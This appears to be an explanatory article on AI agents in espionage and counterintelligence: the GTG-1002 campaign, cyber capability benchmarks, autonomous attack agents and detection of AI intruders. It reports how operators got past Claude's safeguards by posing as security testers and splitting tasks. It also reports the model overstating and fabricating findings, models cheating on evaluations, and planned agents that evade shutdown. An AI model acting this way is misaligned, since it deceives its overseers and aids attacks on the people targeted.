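# Autonomous intelligence and counterintelligence systems with limited human oversight

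## What automated intelligence and counterintelligence are

Governments use "intelligence" to mean information about what other states and groups can do, are doing and intend to do. Some of it is secret and intelligence services have to steal it, but a good deal more is available to anyone in newspapers, shipping records and commercial satellite pictures. Counterintelligence is the work of stopping opponents from learning your secrets, and of turning their attempts to your advantage. For most of the history of both, people did nearly all the thinking. Intelligence services and armed forces now use software for parts of that thinking, and some of the software can act on what it finds.

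### Intelligence work, step by step

Intelligence officers usually describe their work as a cycle. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* divides it into five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. The US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, an official guide to the country's 18 intelligence organisations, adds evaluation as a sixth. The core steps are tasking, collection, analysis and delivery to a decision-maker.

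Suppose a minister worries that a neighbouring state is about to invade. Tasking is when she asks her intelligence service whether the neighbour is massing troops near the border. Collection is gathering whatever might answer that question, so the service points a satellite at a bridge on the main road to the border, intercepts army radio traffic and asks a paid source in the neighbour's transport ministry. Someone usually has to translate the intercepts and count the trucks on the bridge before this material is usable. Analysis is judging what the trucks mean, which might be an exercise, a bluff or a war. Delivery is getting that judgment to the minister while she can still use it. She will probably respond with another question, which starts the cycle again.

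The example of trucks on a bridge comes from Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, in a 2021 interview with Stanford HAI, *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. She said satellites and algorithms count trucks well, but people have to work out why the trucks are there. Advocates of automation now want AI to help with both the counting and the interpretation.

Intelligence can be collected without a spy. Zegart gives the example of a fire in Iran in July 2020 that a weather satellite happened to record. Within a few hours, two private analysts, one in Washington and one in California, had concluded from public images that it was an explosion at the Natanz centrifuge plant, where Iran enriches uranium.

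### The four tasks of counterintelligence

The Senate Intelligence Committee's published text of Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs US intelligence, defines counterintelligence as information and activities to "identify, deceive, exploit, disrupt, or protect against" espionage, sabotage and similar acts by foreign powers. Disrupting a spy and protecting against one both mean keeping the spy from what he wants, so the definition can be reduced to four tasks: detect, block, deceive and exploit.

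Detecting is finding the spy. A security service watches a suspected foreign officer on camera, sees him brush past a stranger in a railway station, and identifies the stranger. Blocking is expelling the officer and arresting the stranger, or, on a computer network, shutting the intruder out. A service might deceive its opponent by sending a "dangle", a false volunteer who walks into the opponent's embassy, offers secrets and hands over whatever his real employers want the other side to believe. A service exploits a captured spy by leaving him in place as a double agent. His old handlers keep sending him questions, from which the service learns what they don't know.

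These tasks conflict, because a service that arrests a spy can no longer feed him false documents. Human counterintelligence officers spend a lot of effort deciding which to do, and anyone who automates the work has to decide in advance, because a system that blocks every intruder on sight can't deceive or exploit any of them.

The work is also unusually prone to error. Baker (2018), a lawyer drawing on his FBI background, points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the opponent is trying to mislead investigators, so it is easy to miss a real plot or waste months on the wrong people. Most of the work also happens at home, where spies hide among the citizens the service exists to protect, and the searches and wiretaps affect those citizens as well.

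### Tools, agents and the loop

An automated collector is a system that gathers intelligence, and an automated defender is one that detects, blocks or deceives a collector. Systems of either kind can differ widely, most importantly in how much they do before a person looks at the result.

The most limited systems only sort data. Zegart describes software that searches satellite images of China and narrows the list of places where surface-to-air missiles might be. An analyst then reviews the remaining locations. If the software is wrong, the analyst wastes time or misses a site, which may be serious, but the software takes no further action.

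An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, now usually a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using tools. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then selects an action, such as running a program or opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the record, and the model selects the next action. In *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, Antoniuk (2026) writes that an agent, unlike a chatbot, can execute commands, run software and carry out tasks for its user. Nobody has to write out the steps beforehand, which makes agents useful but also hard to predict.

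Some agents must wait for a person to approve an action before taking it, while others act without approval. Both kinds may use the same model and tools, and changing a few lines of configuration can turn one into the other.

Military writers and policymakers describe these arrangements by the human's role. A human is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, *on the loop* if the system acts without their approval while they watch and can stop it, and *out of the loop* if no one can intervene in time.

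These terms describe a machine's relation to a particular act, though it is easy to apply them to the whole machine. In Antoniuk's case, the operator of a hacking group called Silent Lynx ran an open-source agent, Hermes, and sent it instructions from a phone. He chose the work, but he had also set the agent up to run certain potentially destructive commands without asking again, so he was not in the loop for those commands. Whether he was on the loop depends on whether he was watching when they ran.

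Human oversight depends as much on the time available as on how the system is configured. Zegart notes that President Kennedy had 13 days to deliberate over the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, that President Bush had about 13 hours after the attacks of September 11, and that a leader today might have 13 minutes or less. A supervisor who needs 13 minutes to understand a situation is out of the loop of any system that finishes in 13 seconds, even if formally responsible for overseeing it.

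The clearest published evidence of how far states want to go with automation concerns a US Army Cyber Command programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the project page specifies an agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight", and other documents describe one that copies itself to nearby devices and erases itself when it has finished. The programme is mainly for attack rather than spying. The documents show what a military would like to buy, but whether a working tool exists is unknown.

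### Machines spying on machines

Intelligence agencies' interest in AI dates back to at least 1964, when the CIA was writing worried reports about Soviet work on "artificial-intelligence". SMA's *A Revolution in Intelligence Affairs?* credits Deborah Barger of the RAND Corporation with a seminal call for a revolution in intelligence affairs in 2005. *Autonomous Systems in the Intelligence Community* (Holzer and Moses, 2015) reviewed uses of autonomous systems for stealth, long surveillance and data processing. In all of this, the machine was a tool under human control.

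Anthony Vinci, a former chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US government with imagery and mapping, dropped that assumption in *The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs*, published in Foreign Affairs on 31 August 2020. In the future, he wrote, "machines will spy on machines", a phrase that became the subject's slogan. Machines would both collect intelligence and use it, as when a network's defence software takes in a report of a new threat and changes its own settings without any official reading the report. They would also make decisions, which would make them targets, since once an opponent leaves decisions to a machine, it is useful to know what that machine detects and how it will respond. In one scenario Vinci sketched, the aim is also to deceive the machine. He expected the ultimate subject of all this work to remain human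 politics, economics and wars.

Vinci argues that competition will cause this. Machine-driven intelligence will run at a speed and scale that people can't match, so a service that routes everything through people will learn things later than its rivals do. No state wants that, so each adopts the machines, even if it would have preferred that no state did. Vinci concluded that nothing could stop the change and that the United States had to embrace it or risk losing its advantage. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, later made much the same case in *Spy vs. AI* in Foreign Affairs, arguing that a race is under way and the United States must be first.

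Officials do reason like this. Help Net Security quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as declaring in 2026 that "speed defines victory in the AI era". But competition pushes a service towards whatever gives it better intelligence, and speed is only part of that. If a service run by machines is quicker but easier to fool, a slower rival with sounder judgment could come out ahead, and competition would then favour keeping people in the loop. The argument therefore supports heavy use of AI much better than it supports removing people. Adoption is also less automatic than Vinci suggests. In 2021 a task force that included Zegart reported that the main obstacle to innovation in American intelligence was a culture attached to old methods and averse to risk.

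Vinci has since been more specific about what people would do. Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026) summarises an interview in which he urged US intelligence "to go all in" on AI, with machines responsible for collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. People would mainly do quality control, with senior analysts checking AI products much as they now check the work of juniors. This would nominally keep a human in the loop for each product, but it assumes that senior analysts can find errors in work that no junior analyst has done by hand.

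### The case for human sources

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make human sources more valuable, the opposite of what one might infer from Vinci. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, gives three reasons and keeps them independent, so that one can be wrong without weakening the others.

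His first point is that AI makes technical collection cheap, so everyone will have it and it will no longer give anyone an advantage. He compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with data and statistical models made fortunes from gamblers who relied on instinct. Now every serious bettor has the models, the odds already reflect them, and the remaining edge comes increasingly from instinct again. For a state, the equivalent of instinct is a human source who knows what a foreign leader intends, or what is on a computer with no outside connection.

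Mulligan's next reason is that AI could hide real communications among fakes. If a country's security service used AI to generate ten convincing fake phone calls for every real one worth intercepting, interception would be useless or worse. A human source may not know what was said on a call but may know that it took place, which is enough to identify it as real.

The last is trust in communication. If AI can imitate any voice and perhaps help defeat encryption, a dead drop (a hidden package that one person leaves and another collects) becomes attractive again, because the agent and the officer can communicate without an electronic system.

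Mulligan himself raises most of the difficulties with his thesis. Sources who invent their reports can now use a language model to invent better ones, and AI-controlled cameras and drones make it harder for an officer to meet anyone unobserved. He thinks surveillance has limits, because many people in a city drop paper cups and no system can tell which cup holds a memory card. But a service can investigate every cup that a known intelligence officer drops, so an officer whose cover fails is in far more trouble than before. This complicates the thesis, because human sources can become more valuable as a result of being harder to recruit, and a service that accepts Mulligan's whole argument might still recruit fewer of them each year.

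Mulligan disagrees with Vinci less than it appears. He allows that the total amount of human intelligence may fall and that intelligence from AI may be better; his claim is about the value of one additional report from a human source. They disagree about who will hold the secrets. Mulligan assumes that people will keep some access to information worth stealing, and he accepts that his argument applies less widely as fewer of them do. If Vinci is right that machines will become the consumers of intelligence and the decision-makers, there may be secrets that no human in the opposing government knows, though a foreign leader's intentions do not yet appear to be among them.

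### What the public can know

Mulligan describes his article as an account of what officers ought to do and, as is typical, makes few claims about what they are doing. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, concluded that agencies appear to use AI in many ways, almost entirely in secret. Outsiders learn about this use from company reports, official remarks, leaked documents, contract documents, tests and history, and some of these are better evidence than others for a given claim.

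Company reports give the most detail. The Silent Lynx case comes from CloudSEK, a Singapore security firm that found the group's server open to the internet with the instructions to the agent still on it. The server is strong evidence of how the operator used Hermes but weaker evidence of who he was. CloudSEK pointed to the Russian language, Kazakh office hours and a home internet connection in Kazakhstan, according to Satter's *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*, but a careful impostor could arrange all three.

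The most recent large case dates from December 2026. Unnamed US officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China had used an AI tool called Artex against several US agencies, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denies it. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI had issued a public alert about Artex in November, but the alert did not connect the tool to these breaches or to China.

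*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) brought the documents behind ECHOTRIBBLE to light. Documents like these establish what an organisation wants, but not that it has it. Tests show what a system can do in an artificial setting. Historical cases show how states have misread one another, but in those cases people did the misreading.

Nobody appears to have published a documented case of two states' fully autonomous services working against each other. In the Silent Lynx operation a person set the tasks, and the reports on Artex mention no automated opponent on the American side. This absence is weak evidence that no such contest has happened. Espionage, as Baker puts it, is the collection of secret information by secret means, and it goes best when the victim never learns of it. Hermes and the Tajik documents became known because somebody forgot to close a server.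 The public record therefore overrepresents careless operations, and a contest between two competent automated services could have taken place without appearing in it.

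## How an AI agent collects intelligence

An AI agent collects intelligence by choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, until it reaches its goal or somebody stops it. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that the agent may also store what it finds in memory for use in later plans.

### The collector's cycle

Suppose the intelligence service of the minister who feared an invasion gives her question to an agent and allows it only public sources. Its goal is to find out whether the neighbour is moving troops by rail. The agent might start by planning to look at every station near the border. It selects a tool that searches commercial satellite pictures, runs the search and gets back a picture of forty loaded flatcars at one station. It stores that result and, without being told to, makes a new plan to check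 whether passenger trains through the station have stopped running. After sixty or seventy rounds of this, it writes a report.

Storage matters because each new plan starts from the notes. If the model mistakes timber wagons for tank transporters in the third round, it will spend the remaining rounds searching for tanks, and its final report will probably claim that there are some. People make this mistake too, but an agent can build on it sixty times in an hour. The cycle has no natural pause in which a colleague might notice the error, so anyone who wants one has to build it in.

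Agents can also divide work. One program splits a large job into small ones and assigns them to several instances of the model, which run at the same time and return their results. A service with enough computing power can therefore pursue many targets at once with a small staff.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

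Human operators entered a target into software they had built around Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. The software broke the operation into small jobs, gave each to an instance of Claude and tracked the overall progress. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got past this training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and by assigning jobs that each looked legitimate by itself. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and, where it got in, collected passwords, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. It kept records throughout, so the operators could stop and resume days later, and Anthropic found signs that the operators passed their access on to other teams. Nearly all the tools were ordinary open-source security software, and the group focused its own engineering on connecting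 them to Claude.

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. It infers this from the volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, far faster than anyone can type. Later accounts claim more. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of "the operation", and Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describe the attack as "fully automated". Anthropic's estimate covers only tactical work, and people chose the targets. Anthropic also did not explain what unit of work it counted. If each request counts equally, an agent that sends thousands of trivial requests will score close to 100 percent, no matter how important the human decisions were.

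According to Anthropic, the operators chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, authorised the use of stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and decided what data to take and keep. Anthropic does not say how often each decision came up, but it gives examples of how long they took. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and human review took five to twenty minutes.

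The operators were involved in the most important steps. But someone with ten minutes to review four hours of work is mostly reviewing the model's summary. Limited review capacity is a problem for every intelligence service that automates its work.

It was a particular problem here because the summaries were unreliable. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented public information as critical discoveries. For a spy, the bad credentials are the less serious error, because the operator finds out when the login fails. When an agent labels a public document a secret, only somebody who knows the subject is likely to notice, and the automation was meant to reduce the need for such people. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

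Outside critics complained that nobody could check Anthropic's account. A security company that exposes a hacking group usually publishes its internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces so that defenders can search their own networks for them, but Anthropic published none. It also gave no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, which it follows by advising security teams to try AI for defence.

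These complaints are fair, although file fingerprints would have helped less than usual because legitimate testers run the same open-source tools. Internet addresses would have helped anyone who suspected an intrusion. In Anthropic's favour, much of the account is unflattering to the company, whose safeguards failed for long enough to let the campaign start and whose model made things up. It seems reasonable to believe that the campaign happened roughly as described, while treating the 80 to 90 percent figure as a company's unaudited estimate and the attribution as an assertion.

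### PROMPTSTEAL and the choice of model

Google reported a more limited use of AI around the same time. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the Russian state-backed espionage group APT28 used a data-mining tool called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets. During the operation, the tool queried an open-source language model through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

With PROMPTSTEAL, a conventional tool did the work and called on a model, the reverse of GTG-1002, where a model did most of the work and called on conventional tools. Ordinary malware carries its instructions with it, so a defender who captures a copy can read them and block the next one. A tool that gets some of its instructions from a model can behave differently each time, which makes it attractive to a spy. But it has to contact the model, and a defender may notice the connection or whoever hosts the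 model may cut it off.

Both groups depended on an American company, which is partly why the public knows about them. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's requests because Claude runs on infrastructure it can monitor, and it ended the group's access by banning its accounts. An intelligence service can avoid such monitoring and bans by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone can download the files of these models, but they are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On cyber tasks, they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A patient intelligence service could easily accept that delay to keep its activity private.

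### Collecting from people

Computer networks hold only some secrets. In September 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposed that AI should also help recruit human sources. *The Digital Case Officer* describes how an AI version of a case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits and runs such sources, would handle each stage of the job. SCSP drew on publicly available information and on workshops with intelligence experts, lawyers and people from AI companies. It argues for what intelligence services could and should build, but offers no evidence that any service has built such a system.

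SCSP illustrates the idea with a story set in 2028. In the targeting stage, a system called MARA searches public, commercial and classified data for people who have access to secrets and a reason to share them. It flags a researcher in a foreign ministry, codenamed ALMOND, who has anonymously posted doubts about the ethics of national research policy and seems frustrated at work and increasingly withdrawn. MARA rates ALMOND's suitability, access and motivation, and suggests an approach.

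In the next stage, assessment and development, a case officer gets to know a target and builds trust. With a human officer's permission, MARA starts a conversation with ALMOND on a technical message board under a false identity and adjusts its tone to suit the replies. After about a week, ALMOND offers a secure way to keep in touch, and the officer takes over. SCSP expects a system like this to manage hundreds of conversations at once, which no human officer could do.

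The last stage is recruitment and handling. The officer meets ALMOND while posing as a corporate recruiter, and MARA supplies prompts through a wearable device. Elsewhere SCSP suggests that AI could also tailor the recruitment pitch to a target's grievances and give recruited sources security advice in real time. It wants an accountable person to have the final say on whether to recruit someone, what to ask of a source, and anything that puts the source or national security at serious risk. It worries that an AI might otherwise exploit a personal tragedy that a human officer would leave alone, though some human officers might exploit it too.

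SCSP acknowledges that a language model wrote the story. The officer in it accepts nearly all of MARA's recommendations, and a real officer who did the same would formally satisfy SCSP's requirement.

SCSP says digital case officers can build rapport and trust through realistic personas, but it also says an algorithm cannot build the trust needed to make someone betray their country. The most consistent reading is that machines can start recruiting a source but people have to finish. That would fit Mulligan's view that human sources will become more valuable, with AI doing the searching. The public evidence on whether this is true is indirect.

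AISI's large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people appeared in *Science* in December 2025. They are more relevant to the message board than to the recruitment pitch, because someone who changes an opinion in an experiment risks nothing, whereas ALMOND risks prison and has good reason to wonder who is writing. The obvious precaution is to ask whether the correspondent is a machine. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask, but an intelligence service would presumably train its own system to lie.

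But the early stages may not require much persuasion. A system that approaches hundreds of people can succeed even if very few respond, and the officer only has to meet those who do. However, every failed approach may reach the target's security service and give it a sample of how the system writes.

### How capable agents are now

In 2026, Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point argued that AI hacking agents can do individual tasks but struggle to combine them into a long operation. Their evidence included a score of zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a test in which an agent has to carry out a whole multi-stage attack. They concluded that fully autonomous operations against sophisticated adversaries would remain out of reach until agents improved.

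The zero was correct, and Irregular, the security firm that runs the test, reported it in its *Model Evaluation*. The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did not complete a scenario either when Irregular tested it, but later models did. The figures below come from those evaluations and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| OpenAI model | Average success on CyScenarioBench | Scenarios solved at least once |
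|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |

The number of scenarios changed between the last two evaluations, but this explains little of the improvement, because Irregular reports 27 percent for Sol in its comparison with Astra. Any argument based on the zero score therefore needs new evidence.

AISI found similar results when it tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It completed an average of 22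 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

A month later AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

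This evidence doesn't establish how an agent would perform against a competent opponent. AISI's ranges are small networks, and the agent starts with access to them. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas avoiding detection is crucial in espionage. Successful runs can also overstate a model's ability, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

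Irregular tests whether a model can avoid detection by security tools, and progress on this has nearly stopped even as models have become far better at breaking in. GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 49 percent. GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at almost everything else, averaged 52 percent, against 51 percent for Sol in the same comparison. This might not matter much to a thief, but an intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's mail for two years needs to stay undetected more than it needs to be good at breaking in.

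Real targets are also harder than simulated ones. On another Irregular test, which uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to place Astra at its "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or tested different targets.

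Dotterrer and colleagues also say that no benchmark measures the judgments a military operation requires, such as when a result is worth the risk of revealing who is behind it, or whether to use a valuable tool that the victim might then discover. The new scores do not refute this. A high score also does not show that an agent can identify what is worth stealing. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which agents pursued minor faults while serious ones were nearby.

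### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

In March 2026, policy researchers gave the name "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) to a system that would have all these abilities. A HACCA can plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. At a minimum, it matches what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million, roughly the level of a serious criminal gang.

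According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, such an agent has to do more than hack. It also has to set up its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, acquire money and computing power, evade shutdown and improve its own performance. GTG-1002 falls well short of this, since people chose the targets and approved the important steps. The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE documents describe something closer, but they list capabilities the Army wants to acquire.

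The researchers estimated that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They assumed that a HACCA would need to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human professional a month, or about 192 working hours. Then they extended two existing trends until they reached that level.

The earlier date comes from software engineering. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that GPT-5.2 succeeded half the time at tasks of about 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 more doublings, which at seven months each would end in late 2028. The later date comes from AISI's cyber tasks, where the figure in mid-2025 was 1 hour 20 minutes. Reaching 192 hours from there takes 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each would end in the second quarter of 2030.

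Both rates now look too slow. AISI revised its doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 in February 2026, then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded even the new trend. It also calculates from METR's results that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. With these faster rates, the same calculation moves the dates to the second half of 2027 for software engineering and the first half of 2028 for cyber tasks. These dates are rough because the faster rates describe tasks at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, while the original estimate used 50 percent. AISI says it cannot yet tell whether the latest models mark a new trend or a single jump, and its own test has few tasks long enough to measure further progress. The longest takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more.

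The bigger weakness is the assumption that these tasks represent espionage. They don't test whether an agent can keep an operation hidden for months or adapt to an opponent who fights back, and a HACCA would arrive only when AI had developed all the necessary skills. If evasion is the slowest to develop, Irregular's nearly flat scores are a reason to expect a HACCA later than calculated. If a HACCA needed to handle six-month tasks rather than one-month tasks, the researchers' own estimate would move to between 2030 and early 2032.

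Agents also become less reliable as tasks get longer. GPT-5.2 can handle software tasks of up to 6 hours 34 minutes with a 50 percent success rate, but only up to 55 minutes at 80 percent. Frequent failure hardly matters when an attacker can easily retry in private, as when developing a way to exploit a flaw, but a single mistake while copying files out of a watched network can expose the whole operation.

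## How automated counterintelligence looks for spies and intruders

Automated counterintelligence systems work in much the same way whether they monitor a street, an office or a network. The software collects records, compares them with a pattern of normal or suspicious behaviour, and gives each person or connection a score. If the score passes a threshold that someone has set, the software raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more spies but also flags more innocent people.

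### Watching people move

A security service hunting foreign case officers needs records of where people go and whom they meet. According to the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), the FBI sorts such records into five kinds: camera images, signals from phones and other devices, financial transactions, travel records such as hotel stays and border crossings, and online data from advertising and social media. The records reveal much more when a service combines them. The audit cites a 2015 MIT finding that four card transactions were enough to identify the cardholder 90 percent of the time, even with names removed.

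The audit's clearest example is from 2018, when a hacker working for a Mexican drug cartel watched the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official among the people going in and out. The hacker used the official's phone number to obtain call records and location data, then used the city's camera system to follow the official and identify the people the official met. According to the FBI agent on the case, the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and witnesses.

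Mulligan describes how software could watch intelligence officers without human involvement. Surveillance of a trained officer used to take several teams, vehicles and a lot of waiting, so only the most capable services could do it regularly. Now cameras outside an officer's home and office, and in transport hubs, can record the officer's movements and help build a model of normal behaviour. When the officer passes a stranger, the system scores the encounter as a possible brush pass, in which two people hand something over as they walk by each other. Face recognition then identifies the stranger, and extra surveillance of that person can start immediately. Nobody has to approve any of these steps, although most strangers who pass an officer in the street have nothing to do with espionage.

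In Mulligan's example, an officer hides a memory card in a paper cup and drops the cup as if it were litter. If the card is loose and the officer puts the cup down gently, the software can detect the unnatural movement. Officers will therefore need better technique, and they will also need better cover because a service can inspect whatever a known officer drops. Mulligan expects officers with no official link to their government to play a growing role. Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor, sold the names of trainees to Moscow. Mulligan considers that damage manageable but thinks a similar leak today could be catastrophic.

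The argument is stronger for one act than for a whole operation, because somebody has to collect the cup. Mulligan himself quotes the columnist David Ignatius on cameras that record the officer's visit to a site and the source's visit a week later. If a camera covers the spot and the service keeps the footage, the cup no longer looks like litter once a defence ministry official picks it up.

Mulligan also describes a "stalemate" between spy and counterspy. Officers on their way to a meeting take long detours to expose anyone following them. Software like that used to choose shop locations can help an officer choose a meeting place and plan the detour. But the security service can run the same software to predict what it will recommend. Mulligan proposes that officers use these tools but add their own independent, idiosyncratic judgment.

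Choosing a route may not require human judgment. An officer needs to be unpredictable, but people have habits, which the cameras have been recording. Software that picked at random from a hundred good routes might be harder to predict than an officer following instinct. The officer would still be useful for rejecting a route that no ordinary person would walk.

Outsiders can't tell how well any state's system works. Some FBI and CIA officials have called the threat to their operations "existential", but the audit's pages on the CIA's experience are blacked out. China and Russia do not appear to publish error rates. Lawfare, an American national security publication, reports that Russia exploited cameras to help target sites in Kyiv. Finding a building is much easier than finding a spy, so this is evidence that Russia can use other people's cameras, but not that it can find spies with them.

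### Monitoring cleared staff

Counterintelligence services also look for spies among their own government's employees. The United States used to reinvestigate people with security clearances periodically. In June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) ended nearly all of these reinvestigations in favour of continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The agency is responsible for 85 percent of the federal government's clearance decisions, according to a DCSA fact sheet (2025).

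Continuous vetting automatically checks records on everyone enrolled. One source is Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints it holds. DCSA began enrolling contractors in Rap Back in April 2026. When a check turns something up, the system alerts security staff, who decide what to do.

In practice, an alert can affect an employee before anyone has resolved it, although officially a person reviews it first. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports a contractor's complaint that unresolved alerts had stopped some employees from moving into new positions. At the Department of Homeland Security, more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter took an average of 13 days each to review. The department rated 92 percent of them low risk, 6 percent medium and 2 percent (about 10,000 alerts) high. Few of the people flagged are likely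 to be spies, since the checks also find arrests and other problems unrelated to espionage.

Pending alerts that need further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Thirty-nine agencies use a service that decides less complex vetting cases automatically, which gets people to work weeks sooner. Wrongful approvals could go unnoticed for years because nobody complains about them, as employees do about wrongful delays.

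Arrest records are a poor guide to espionage. Employers also monitor what staff do on their computers, using software that reads logins, emails and file transfers, compares them with normal behaviour, and scores each employee, often daily. Language models can now do the scoring, with very uneven results. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark that uses an invented company, found that two models with the same overall score for identifying insider threats had very different false alarm rates in normal activity. The rate was 2.1 percent for DeepSeek v3.2 and 81.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek flagged three people in total and Llama flagged 41.

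### Telling an AI intruder from a person

A network defender starts with the traces a visitor leaves. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examines several, including information about the visitor's internet address, the way its software sets up encryption, and the technical details its browser reveals. Websites can also record how a visitor moves the mouse. Detection software scores how closely these traces resemble those of a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Telling them apart is difficult because agents use the same browsers and interfaces as everybody else, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can pose as an agent.

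Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a web browser. Three of the four detectors that could answer only "human" or "bot" mistook 30 to 39 percent of the agents for humans. When the researchers added "agent" as a third answer, the detectors caught every agent. The method still worked when the agent's cursor replayed a real person's recorded movements.

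Mechanical signs unrelated to the model's reasoning gave the agents away. Playwright, the program Claude used to control the browser, does not produce the raw signals that a physical mouse sends, so clicks arrive without the movement that normally precedes them. Two measurements, the rate of mouse events and the share of clicks with no preceding movement, were enough to catch every agent.

The detectors may have reached a perfect score partly by learning to tell the tasks apart, because the human recordings came from people solving the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, while the agents filled in forms, read Wikipedia and did other tasks. The result also depends on one way of controlling a browser. An intelligence service could try to write software that produces the missing signals, and an agent that breaks into a server from a command line doesn't use a mouse.

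On a server, the defender sees only the requests that arrive and the commands that run. Speed is one clue that the intruder is an AI, since no person could have typed as fast as GTG-1002's agents worked. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, also tried to identify the model and its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They built decoy services that require the intruder to reveal something about itself to get what it wants. A service might, for example, require a written explanation of a change before it releases passwords. Models word such explanations differently, so the researchers compared the text with samples from known models.

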